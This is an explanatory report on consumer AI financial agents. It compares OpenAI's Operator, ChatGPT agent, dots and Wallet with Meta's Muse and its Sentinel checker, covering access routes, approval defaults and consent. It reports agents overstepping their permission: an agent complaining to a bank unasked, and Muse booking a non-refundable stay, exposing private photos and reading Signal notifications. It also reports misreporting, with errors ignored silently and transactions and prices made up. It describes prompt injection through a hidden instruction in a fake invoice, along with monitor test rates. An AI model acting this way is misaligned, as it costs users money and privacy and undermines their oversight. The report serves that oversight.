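# AI agents with access to personal finances: safety defaults, user understanding and informed consent

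## What a financial agent is and how it reaches an account

A financial agent is an AI system that can read a person's financial accounts or spend, move or commit that person's money. Companies have sold such systems to consumers since 2025. OpenAI's agents can shop on websites, and Meta's assistant Muse can analyse a user's bank data. Robinhood, a US brokerage, has launched agentic trading and an agentic credit card, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Mother Jones's *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 large US banks had found agents they never approved operating in customers' accounts, typically after the customers had handed over their logins. Most disputes about these products concern what an agent may do without asking, what its user believes it may do, and whether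 the user knew enough to agree.

### Agents, chatbots and standing orders

A chatbot may give sound advice on how to avoid an overdraft, but the user still has to log in and move the money. A standing order moves money without any judgment. The customer fixes the amount, payee and dates in advance, and the bank sends, for example, $900 to the landlord on the first of every month, whatever else is happening in the account.

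An agent works from a goal. If the user tells it to keep the account out of overdraft, it can check the balance, find the rent and card bill due that week, work out the shortfall, move that sum from savings without anyone having set the amount beforehand, and check again on Friday. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market survey for the US nonprofit FinRegLab, describes systems that pursue high-level goals, potentially with little human involvement once the user has set those goals.

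A financial agent is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT. Other software gives the model tools, such as web search, a link to bank data or control of a browser. The model picks a tool, gets the result back as text and picks the next step, repeating this until the task is finished or something stops it.

Some older automation was more flexible than a standing order. Trading bots have monitored markets and placed orders for years, and robo-advisers rebalance portfolios, but both work within narrow boundaries. The older statistical models that banks use to screen for fraud always return the same output for the same input. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different results on different days. Quick and colleagues add that testing each component in isolation may not show how the whole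 system will behave. Unlike with a standing order, someone who gives an agent a goal does not know exactly what will leave the account.

Sellers use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for a system that can only give advice. Such a system still counts as a financial agent under the definition above if it can read the user's accounts.

### What supporters expect

Supporters expect the largest gains for households that get no financial advice now, many of which cannot afford a professional. Financial Health Network reports in *The Data Gap in AI Financial Guidance Tools* (2026) that 7% of US consumers use an AI chatbot for financial advice, up from 3% a year earlier, though it notes that other studies find much higher rates. Trust in the advice remains low. The organisation expects people poorly served by mainstream finance to gain the most from a well-designed tool and lose the most from a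 badly designed one.

Quick and colleagues interviewed people from banks, technology firms, government and civil society, who described what an agent could do beyond giving advice. It could watch balances and due dates and move money in time to avoid an overdraft fee. It could also cut back on subscriptions, ask several creditors for more time, look for a cheaper loan, or help with an application for a government benefit that has complicated eligibility rules. Some interviewees hoped for a "leapfrog", in which poorer households would get the tailored advice and follow-through that human advisers have so far provided to wealthier ones. In 2025, general-purpose agents of this kind were still in development.

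A little evidence comes from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's laboratory tests of a simpler automated tool, which helps people spread repayments across several debts to reduce interest and fees. According to Quick and colleagues' account, participants with lower financial literacy gained the most and were the most willing to pay for the help. Those with high literacy, and those who distrusted algorithms, were more likely to override the recommendations and therefore save less. On average, participants would not pay extra for a version that included explanations, and the explanations did not help them allocate payments better on their own afterwards. A repayment tool in a laboratory is quite different from an agent with a live bank connection, but the result suggests that the people with the most to gain from automated help may be the least equipped to check it.

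Those people may not take it up. Surveys by the nonprofit CommonWealth, which Quick and colleagues also summarise, found that people on low and moderate incomes had used chatbots less than wealthier people and felt less comfortable with automated investment advice. Within that group, interest was higher among people who were younger, Black or Hispanic, or had recently been through financial hardship.

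In May 2026 FinRegLab (2026) opened an initiative on "personal financial agents", tools that gather a consumer's financial information and can also carry out advice tailored to that person. It plans to work with the companies that build them on measures of the agents' performance and long-term effects on users, with particular attention to low- and moderate-income households. Its open questions include how much transparency and control users need and how firms should handle conflicts of interest. The advisory board includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, and the heads of the Center for Responsible Lending and the National Foundation for Credit Counseling. JPMorgan Chase and the Capital One Foundation fund the project, so some of the money comes from firms with a direct stake in the resulting standards.

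### Four routes to the money

To do any of this, an agent needs access to the money, or at least to the account records. The narrowest kind is read-only access, which lets an agent see account data but not move money or change settings. It usually runs through an aggregator, a company such as Plaid that links apps to banks. With this access, an agent could use purchase records to tell a household whether it spends too much on eating out, an example given in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

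Aggregators have collected the data in two ways. In the older one, screen scraping, the aggregator showed the customer a page that looked like the bank's own, took the username and password, logged in as the customer and copied the data, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data*. In the newer one, the customer logs in at the bank, and the aggregator receives a token, a piece of code that represents a limited permission. Stripe, which sells connections of this type, describes the token in *Screen scraping vs. APIs* as scoped and revocable, meaning that it covers only defined access and can be cancelled. Both methods are still in use. Mother Jones reports that many Plaid users either hand over their bank login or grant access through the bank's portal. The choice matters in a way the user may not notice, because the bank can enforce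 a read-only limit on a token, while a password opens the whole account and leaves it to the aggregator to keep to that limit.

On the token route, the bank knows who is collecting data, what they collect, when the customer consented and when that consent expires. The customer can also see the permission and revoke it. This account comes from Akoya (2026), a company that sells its own data connections, but it is uncontroversial. Revoking permission stops further collection but does not by itself delete what the agent has already copied. Some of the people Quick and colleagues spoke to worried that agents with long memories would reuse sensitive data in ways the customer never agreed to.

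Banks that block agents at the login page may still allow this route. Citigroup permits limited read-only access through approved providers, and the brokerage Charles Schwab is building a connection through which outside AI tools could retrieve balances but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab's version will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. The standard does not make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to set that restriction itself.

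Credential sharing allows far broader access. The user gives the agent their own login, and the agent can then do more or less what the customer can do online, even if the user wanted only a spending summary. That may include paying bills, adding a payee or changing the contact address. The bank sees only a login with the right password, perhaps thousands of times a month by Akoya's estimate. It may not notice the agent, or it may mistake the agent for a thief and lock the customer out, a risk that National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514* raises. Most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves, so the customer's permission does not mean that the bank has authorized the agent.

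To remove the agent's access, the customer has to change the password and, where the bank offers the option, end any open sessions, because the bank holds no separate permission to cancel. Deleting the app may not be enough, since the company behind it may have stored the login.

With a card or a digital wallet, the agent can pay without access to the bank account. A one-time card is a card number that works for a single purchase, often up to a set amount. This limit is called a spending cap, and the agent cannot exceed it because it is enforced outside the AI model. An agent given a $70 card to buy a child's winter coat may buy the wrong coat, but it cannot buy one for $400. A wallet restricts the agent less, since it stays linked to a card or a balance and can pay many merchants. The AI search company Perplexity announced a link to PayPal and Venmo wallets in May 2025, and Mastercard's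 Agent Pay lets approved agents make card purchases.

The card issuer sees a merchant, an amount and a time, as it does for any online purchase, but it may not see that an agent was involved. Quick and colleagues point out that on a large shopping platform even the merchant and its bank may be unable to tell. The user can end the agent's access by cancelling the card or unlinking the wallet, and a one-time card number stops working after one use. Ending access doesn't cancel a contract, so if the agent has signed the household up for a year at a gym, the household may still owe the money.

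The user can also open a separate account for the agent and fund it with, say, $500 to invest. The agent may be allowed to act freely within that account, and the balance limits how much it can lose, provided that the account allows no borrowing and does not refill itself from the main one. A firm that opened the account for this purpose knows that an agent is operating it. The household's main bank sees the transfer out but not what the agent does with the money. To withdraw access, the user disconnects the agent and moves the remaining money back, which may require selling whatever the agent bought.

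### Defaults, interrupts and mental models

The way an agent reaches an account limits what it can do there. Within that limit, its behaviour depends on its settings, when it stops, and what its user expects of it. For example, a couple might let an agent pay the household bills.

A safety default is a protective setting that applies unless the user changes it. For example, the couple's agent might come with a rule that it can pay only companies they have paid before. Defaults matter because people worn down by cookie notices and privacy policies tend to accept whatever is already switched on, as Quick and colleagues note.

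An interrupt is any point at which the agent must stop, either because it has to ask the user something or because the user halts it. For example, one partner might press stop after seeing the agent type the wrong account number for the landlord. An approval request is also an interrupt. The agent shows a proposed action, such as paying the electricity company $142 from the joint account, and waits for the user's yes or no. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve without reading when requests are frequent, as the couple may start to do after thirty requests in a week.

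The agent's scope of authority is the set of actions the couple have allowed. Anything the agent does outside that scope is overreach, whether or not it causes a loss. For example, CBS News mentions agents that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

A mental model is a user's working belief about what the agent can do, will do and is allowed to do. One partner may think the agent can only look at the account, because she has only asked it about the grocery bill, when it also has the password. Quick and colleagues cite behavioural research in which many consumers overestimated how much oversight they keep in digital settings, so her mistake would not be unusual.

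Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, message or file that leads an agent to follow instructions from someone other than its user. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, and can confuse them. A fake invoice in the couple's inbox might contain a line in white type on a white background that tells the agent to send this month's rent to a new account. In the opinion column *Rogue AI agents in bank accounts spark Wall Street security crackdown*, Fong counts such attacks among the reasons for the banks' alarm. How much harm an attack can do depends on how the agent reaches the account. An agent with the password could send the rent, while one with read-only access could not, though it might still leak the couple's account data.

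### Informed consent

Informed consent, an idea familiar from medicine and research on human subjects, has four elements. Disclosure means the provider states the facts that matter, for instance that the agent can send money as well as look at balances. Understanding means the user has taken in those facts. Voluntariness means the user could have refused, and agreed without being pressured or tricked. Authorisation means the user actually gives permission. A customer who ticks the box without reading the terms has authorised the agent but has not given informed consent.

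## OpenAI's agents: how the approval rules changed from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released three consumer agents between January 2025 and September 2026: Operator, ChatGPT agent and dots. OpenAI trained the first two to refuse bank transfers and to ask before most actions with lasting effects, and both stopped on sensitive websites when the user looked away. Dots work around the clock, often with nobody watching, and in December 2026 OpenAI announced that they had become less likely to repeat a request for permission. The rule on card payments became stricter over the same period. Operator's purchases waited for the user's approval only if the model stopped to ask. With ChatGPT Wallet, which dots can use to pay, the card network issues a working card number only after the user approves the purchase.

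### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for a small group of users. The model worked from screenshots of a web page, using mouse clicks and keystrokes, so it could order groceries or book a table on an ordinary website. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sets out the rules Operator worked under. A system card is a developer's description of a product's risks, safeguards and test results.

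OpenAI sorted tasks by how much harm they could do and how hard it would be to undo. When a mistake would do little harm, as in buying shoes, Operator could find a pair and go to the checkout, but it had to check with the user before completing the order. It had to refuse to buy or sell shares, carry out banking transactions or make what OpenAI called high-stakes decisions. The January card does not list the banking transactions, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, gives account transfers as an example of high-stakes financial tasks and reports how often Operator refused such tasks, so the ban must have included transfers.

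In a test using artificial requests, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused. It was trained to refuse them, which makes refusal likely but does not guarantee it. OpenAI also blocked some websites outright, which does not depend on the model's judgment, but it used those blocks for sites linked to harmful or illegal activity.

For less risky tasks, Operator had to stop just before the step that would take effect. In one example from the card, a user asks it to delete all the emails under one Gmail label. Operator selects them, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. The same rule covered completing a purchase, sending an email and deleting a calendar event, but not searching or comparing.

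OpenAI added Watch Mode for sites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email. On these sites, Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or left the page, and a notice let the user keep the task paused or return to monitor it. Watch Mode could not confirm that a user at the screen was reading it.

### What the Operator tests measured

OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use, such as shopping and managing email, and it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took a few minutes to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or possibly serious: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery. With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Only the food order, among the five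 worst errors, involved spending, so the test gives little idea of how the agent would handle a rent payment.

OpenAI tested Operator's approval requests, which it calls confirmations, on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for approval in 92% of the cases where it should have.

According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%, but the card does not explain how OpenAI calculated this figure. It is close to the share of risky actions for which the agent asked for confirmation, and a reduction that large would require users to catch nearly every mistake put in front of them. The test on 607 tasks measured how often the agent asked and did not include users who had to spot a wrong address or amount.

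OpenAI tested the model's resistance to prompt injection with 31 scenarios, each of which had worked against an earlier version of the model. The attacks still worked against the final model in 23% of the scenarios, or about seven, compared with 62% without any safeguards and 47% when OpenAI relied only on written instructions to the model. OpenAI reviewed the failures by hand and considered one of them truly concerning. That one was caught by the prompt injection monitor, a separate program that scanned the screen and paused the agent when it detected a suspected attack. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens.

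Those results are good, but they cover attacks that OpenAI already knew about. After one testing session turned up new attacks, the company updated the monitor, and its detection rate rose from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI could fix the monitor quickly, but the monitor could miss a substantial share of attacks until it was fixed. The outside testers were also told to avoid real harm, and some used mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledges that their findings may not reflect the worst that could happen in real use.

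In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to the newer o3. When it reran the tests, OpenAI (2025) found that the confirmation rate had risen from 92% to 94% and that the agent now asked before every financial transaction in the test set. Susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%. The agent also refused fewer acceptable tasks, with the rate falling from 30% to 13%.

### ChatGPT agent

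On 17 July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's browser with deep research, its tool for writing long reports from online sources. The new product, ChatGPT agent, could also run code and read files in linked services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's July system card, the agent kept Operator's approach of refusing some tasks and asking for approval before others. It had to refuse account transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods, and it had to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email.

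Watch Mode now explicitly covered banking. It switched on when the agent used its visual browser while logged in to an email or bank account, and it stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI evidently expected some users to give the agent access to their bank accounts. The agent could browse an account while the user watched, but its training was supposed to keep it from moving money.

OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, so a hostile web page could not trick the agent into revealing something the user had told ChatGPT months before. The company said it might revisit the decision.

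In the July card OpenAI compared the new agent with both versions of Operator:

| Test of the model's behaviour | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before a relevant action | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes tasks such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
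| Resisted theft of data it would first have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The new agent was better at ignoring stray instructions but worse than the o3 version of Operator at refusing transfers and protecting data. It failed to refuse 11% of the high-stakes financial requests. A transfer the model failed to refuse should still have triggered an approval request and Watch Mode, so the 11% is not the rate at which money would have left an account. These tests covered the model alone, so the rates for data theft also leave out the effect of OpenAI's monitors and filters.

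ChatGPT agent asked for approval before 100% of the financial transactions in OpenAI's test. OpenAI does not report how many transactions that was, and 100% of 20 would be much weaker evidence than 100% of 2,000. Small differences between the other results also deserve caution. OpenAI earlier reported confirmation rates of 92% and 94% for the two versions of Operator, then gave slightly lower figures for both in July. It also considers ChatGPT agent's 91% an underestimate, because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

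These rates changed little over the following year. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi summarised OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as about 94% for confirmations in general and almost 100% for financial transactions. He took this to mean that the model flags the actions people care about most, but worried that the result might not carry over to actions the testers had not thought to look for.

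### Bank data and plans for payments

In May 2026 OpenAI added read-only bank connections to ChatGPT through Plaid. ChatGPT can't make payments through these connections, so the user's main decision is whether to connect an account. Once the account is connected, ChatGPT can read its data without asking permission each time.

That single decision can come to cover more as the product changes. In its announcement of 2 December 2026, OpenAI says that a dot can use information the user chooses to share through ChatGPT's Finances plugin, for instance to flag a subscription that has become more expensive. A person who connected an account to ask a chatbot about grocery spending may now be sharing the data with an agent that can also shop. The bank connection is still read-only, but the agent has other ways to pay, and what it learns from the account can influence what it buys.

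OpenAI was working on payments at the same time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) covered a June partnership between Visa and OpenAI that could eventually let agents pay with authenticated card credentials. One proposed use was for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to buy computing services by itself within limits the user sets. The companies did not yet know exactly what the payments would look like for users. Instant Checkout, OpenAI's previous attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, had struggled.

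### Dots

OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement of 29 September 2026, describes dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything". A user creates a dot, connects apps to it and gives it work by message or call. The Indian Express reported that dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most advanced models, at launch and stumbled a few times during the live demonstrations.

Each dot has a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre with its own browser, which is separate from the user's devices unless the user chooses to connect them. A dot therefore does not automatically have access to the tax returns on a family's laptop, and it can keep working after the user has closed the laptop. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that users can open the dot's computer at any time to check on it. Checking is optional, whereas Watch Mode required the user to be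 present for the agent to continue. The launch coverage does not mention Watch Mode, which would be hard to combine with an agent that works overnight.

A dot signs in to websites with saved passwords that are hidden from the AI model. In December OpenAI extended this to logins stored in the user's 1Password vault (a commercial password store) and in ChatGPT's own Password Manager, which a dot can fill in with the user's approval. Because the model does not have the passwords, a prompt injection cannot make it reveal them. But this is still credential sharing, and hiding the password does not limit what the dot can do inside the account.

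When the dot has no assigned task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research, looking through connected apps for something useful. A stronger limit applies in this mode. Its tools are read-only, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser or computer. The software around the model enforces this limit, so a confused or manipulated model cannot bypass it. One tester's dot found that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and sent it only after the tester approved.

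The read-only limit covers only this unprompted work. A user who asks a dot to watch the internet bill and get a better price has assigned it a task, even if the dot works on it for months without further input. During that task, the dot follows the ordinary rules on when to act and when to ask. Someone who has heard that dots are "read-only in the background" could easily expect more protection than they get.

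OpenAI sets the ordinary rules for when a dot acts independently and when it asks for approval, and these built-in rules are the safety default. Users can add rules requiring approval for particular actions. They can also manage a dot's permissions through ChatGPT's existing app controls.

In December OpenAI added an activity view. Tapping the dot's profile shows its work in progress across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, and what it is monitoring in the background. The user can review recent results and delete tasks the dot should no longer handle. This helps when people forget what they have asked for, a problem specific to long-running agents. It will not prevent a mistaken purchase or email before the user next opens the app.

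Dots also have memory, which OpenAI had withheld from ChatGPT agent. They carry context from one channel to another and learn how the user likes to work. This makes them more useful but also gives an attacker more to steal. Prompt injection remains a risk for such agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on another OpenAI model succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat.

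### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan and had extended it to the cheaper Plus plan by 2 December. Users enter their card details once, in a secure form separate from the chat. According to Business Today's *Is OpenAI bringing ChatGPT Wallet to India?*, they need to read the Wallet terms and a privacy notice before adding the card, and their bank may require a further check.

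When the dot is ready to pay, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card. To approve the purchase, they must pass a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the payment network then issues a token, a substitute for the real card with its own number, security code and expiry date, and the dot uses it at the shop's normal checkout. Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card details. Wallet also records what the user authorised the dot to buy, which could matter in a later dispute.

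OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) claims that this is the first wallet for agents to combine hidden card details with a security check on every purchase. The order of the steps is an improvement on Operator because a model that does not ask for approval gets no token and cannot pay through Wallet. The scan also makes it harder for a child with an unlocked phone to approve a purchase. However, users can still approve a purchase without reading the screen, and a tired user can scan a fingerprint as quickly as they can press "yes".

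OpenAI cautions that an approved payment does not always mean the shop has accepted the order, so buyers should look for the shop's confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. The shop remains responsible for deliveries and returns, and the card's usual protections apply to eligible disputes.

Many online shops store customers' cards, so a dot signed in to one might be able to order without Wallet. Whether it asked the user first would then depend on its general rules about when to ask. OpenAI promises that users review and approve every purchase, but it makes this promise when describing Wallet, and the December announcement does not discuss cards stored by shops.

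OpenAI requires users to approve every purchase, but it plans to let them approve purchases in advance within rules on spending limits, product categories and time periods. Users could not set such rules at launch. For a household that buys the same $60 of groceries every week, a face scan for each order adds work and probably little safety. A limit of $80 a week at one supermarket might protect that household better than 52 hurried scans a year, if the wallet or the card network enforces the limit.

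### The rules compared

| Stage | What the agent refuses or cannot do | What needs approval | What runs without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Banking transactions, including transfers; share trades; high-stakes decisions | Completing purchases, sending emails, deleting items. The user must be present on sites such as email | Searching, comparing, going to the checkout |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Account transfers, gambling, regulated goods | Completing purchases, sending emails. The user must be present on email and banking sites | Browsing, research, reading linked files |
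| Plaid connection, May 2026 | Moving money, because access is read-only | Connecting the account | Reading and analysing account data |
| Dots, September 2026 | Launch coverage names no refused financial tasks | Actions that the built-in rules or the user's own rules reserve | Read-only background research; other actions that the rules allow |
| Dots with Wallet, November and December 2026 | The December announcement names no refused financial tasks | Every Wallet purchase; filling in a saved login; "important actions" | As in September, with fewer repeat requests for permission already given |

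OpenAI told users in 2025 that its agents would refuse to transfer money between accounts. It did not say in its December announcement whether dots still refuse transfers, ask first or handle them in some other way. For anyone with a bank account, this is the most important uncertainty in the table.

### Permission already given

In the December announcement, OpenAI says a dot is "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still checks with the user before important actions. Suppose the couple who let an agent pay their household bills ask a dot to deal with a rise in their internet bill, a task OpenAI advertises. The dot asks whether it may write to the provider, and they agree. The provider replies with a question about their current plan. If the dot had to ask before every reply, its request might arrive while they were both at work, and the discount might expire before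 either of them saw the request. A second request would also add to approval fatigue without giving them any new information, and it would be unnecessary if they had meant their first approval to cover the whole exchange.

Then the provider offers the old price of $60 a month in return for a new two-year contract. The couple have allowed the dot to write to the provider, and accepting the offer takes one more message. They may think they only gave permission to ask for a discount. If the dot treats that permission as covering the acceptance, they will owe $1,440 over two years, and they won't have seen a Wallet screen, because nobody has made a card payment yet.

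To predict what the dot will do, the couple would have to know how closely a new action must resemble the one they approved and how long a permission lasts. Here the provider and subject are the same, but the financial consequences are very different. Their approval of one email in October might still apply in March, or it might have ended with the task. It is also unclear whether a dot relies only on explicit permission or also infers it from what users usually approve. OpenAI mentions in the same passage that dots have become better at remembering how their users like to work, and someone who has approved ten similar emails has arguably shown a preference without agreeing to an eleventh.

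The couple would also need to know what counts as "important". The agent will ask for their approval before every Wallet purchase. But cancelling an insurance policy, accepting a contract or booking a restaurant that charges for no-shows can also cost money, and the announcement does not specify whether these actions count as important.

Users could resolve some of this themselves. A custom rule that the dot must always ask before accepting a contract would address the problem with the internet bill, if OpenAI gives such a rule priority over an earlier approval. But the people most likely to write that rule have already foreseen the problem. The activity view lists tasks and results, but the announcement does not mention a list of past permissions that users could check and withdraw one at a time. OpenAI's new Privacy Center also covers what dots can access and do, and may answer some of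 these questions.

OpenAI does not state in the announcement how much less often dots now ask for approval, or how often they wrongly reuse an earlier permission. It links to a dots system card about its tests of protections such as waiting for approval before sending an email, but quotes no results from it. The rates for Operator and ChatGPT agent can't be used as estimates for dots, because those agents used different models and OpenAI measured whether they asked before actions on a list. When an earlier approval can cover a later action, whether a dot should ask again depends on what the user meant to approve. One useful test would be to give a dot permission to request a discount, offer it the two-year contract, and count how often it accepts without asking.

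## Meta's Muse: a second program that checks the agent's actions

OpenAI trained the model behind Operator and ChatGPT agent to decide for itself when to stop and ask the user. Meta's agent, Muse, proposes an action, and a separate program called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026, about five months after first delaying the release to improve security.

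### What Muse can reach

At launch, any adult in the US could use Muse through a phone app, a website or WhatsApp. Most of it is free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta brought it to the UK in November.

Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* reports that Muse connects to Meta's own apps and to outside services such as Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable and Apple Health. Muse can also set up its own connection to any service with a public API, a documented way for other software to link to it. An App Store listing that appeared before the launch suggested that Muse might connect to bank accounts and card providers to track spending. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*, thought Muse might instead use the statements that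 banks send by email. Email alone can reveal financial information. In Mint's *I tried Meta's Muse AI agent*, the reviewer gave Muse read-only access to her Gmail, and it found a dentist's bill she had forgotten.

Like a dot, Muse has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse's computer is a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Muse contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) advertises jobs such as selling a car and lowering a bill, which can take days and end with somebody agreeing to a price.

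### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a parent asks Muse to find white trainers in a child's size 3, for under $60, in time for a birthday on Saturday, and then closes the app. Muse draws up a plan, searches for shops that have the size, and compares prices and delivery dates. The parent can view the agent's browser at any point, take it over or stop the task, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

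Sentinel must approve anything Muse tries to send to the internet. Both programs run on the same virtual machine, but Meta separates them at the system level, which should prevent Muse from altering or skipping the check. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes Sentinel as a gate on outgoing traffic, not a content filter. If so, hidden instructions on a shop's page could still mislead Muse, and Sentinel would be meant to block whatever Muse then tried to do.

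Looking at trainers is a low-risk action that Sentinel can allow. Buying them requires the parent's approval, so Muse shows the parent the proposed order. GeekRadar reports that Meta says every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. This promise is broader than OpenAI's, which covers only purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

Once the parent agrees, Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from Stripe. The Paypers reports that Link generates a one-time card for each transaction. According to Stripe, however, Muse pays with the user's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link. At other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. A user who has read about the one-time card may therefore expect a spending cap on orders paid with a saved method, which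 do not have one.

Muse then adds the purchase to its audit trail, a record of everything it has done and plans to do.

A stolen card number and an unwanted purchase are different harms, and most of these steps deal with only one of them:

| Step | Does it protect the card details? | Does it protect against an unwanted purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage for passwords and cards | Yes. Muse can use them without seeing them | No |
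| Sentinel's check | Partly. It can stop data from leaving | Partly. It can block an order or send it to the user |
| Approval request | No | Yes, if the request is accurate and the user reads it |
| One-time card from Link | Yes. The shop never gets the real number | Only by limiting the amount |
| Audit trail | No | No, but it helps the user notice a mistake and return the goods |

If Muse mistakenly puts a size 4 in the basket at $55, the order is still within budget, so Link will issue a card for that amount and the real card number will stay hidden. Sentinel might catch the error if it compares the order with the original request, but Meta has not claimed that it makes this comparison. The parent has to notice the size on the approval screen. Link's purchase protections, which include free returns on eligible orders, may help afterwards.

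Stripe could provide a further check outside Meta's software. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says users can review and approve each spending request in Link's own app. If Stripe withholds the card until the user approves there, the money would not be released just because Muse and Sentinel both failed. But Link also lets users approve a budget and leave the agent to spend it. If a Muse user could do that, only Meta's software would enforce Meta's promise of one approval per purchase.

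### When Muse asks

Users choose which services Muse connects to and can restrict it to read-only access. Axios reports that they can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Users who set a limit know how long a permission lasts, which is one of the questions OpenAI left open about dots.

Muse's default safety setting is "ask for some actions", according to Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*. Muse asks for approval when it judges that consent matters and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks. Users can switch to "always ask". Meta executives told Axios they wanted to avoid approval fatigue. On this view, a parent who has not had to approve each search for trainers will read the order more carefully before approving it.

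Engadget's reviewer pointed out that the default works only if Meta's AI can tell which actions are low-risk, and suggested that new users might start with "always ask" and relax it later. Since purchases need approval under either setting, the choice between them matters most for actions that commit money without a checkout. Mint's reviewer gave Muse four dates and her preferred sitters, logged in to a childcare platform, and made lunch while Muse made the reservations. She had chosen the dates herself, so Muse did only what she had authorized. A booking on the wrong date could still have cost her a cancellation fee, and a user cannot easily predict whether Sentinel will treat a booking as a purchase or a routine form.

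Muse's settings also don't cover everything it can read. Reuters reported in November (in a story published by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d!*) that Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She had not connected Signal and did not remember being asked. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. Reuters then tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it got them from notifications on an Android phone and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. An iPhone blocked the request.

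Many banks send alerts as notifications too, so someone who has never connected a bank account to Muse could still be showing it their balance. Meta replied that Muse can enter other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant, and Google said the same about Android notifications. Even so, a person may tap "allow" during set-up without knowing what it covers. Apple has since restricted the tools Muse used on the Mac, but permissions users had already granted stay in force, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*.

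### The delayed launch and the problems employees reported

Meta had postponed the release in April to make Muse more secure. Its vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, told Reuters that the extra work had let Muse "cross the threshold" and meet Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. He gave no figures for those requirements, and said it was impossible to promise that Muse would never make a mistake. NDTV syndicated the Reuters story as *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*.

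Employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch. One had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without telling the employee. Another reported that an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party had worked around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Other employees were delighted, including one who called Muse "the third participant" after relying on it so heavily for travel arrangements on a three-week honeymoon.

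On launch day Meta wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but predicted that its safety systems would make them rarer and less damaging. In one of more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed in November, an employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the employee's account is accurate, the approval step failed in at least one version of the product.

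Other employees said that Muse had told them about transactions that never took place, or had made up prices for things they did buy, which cost them money. More approval requests will not solve the problem of invented prices. If the amount on the approval screen comes from the agent and not from the shop's checkout, even a careful user can approve the wrong sum. A one-time card limited to the approved amount should decline the higher charge, but the charge would go through on a card saved with the shop.

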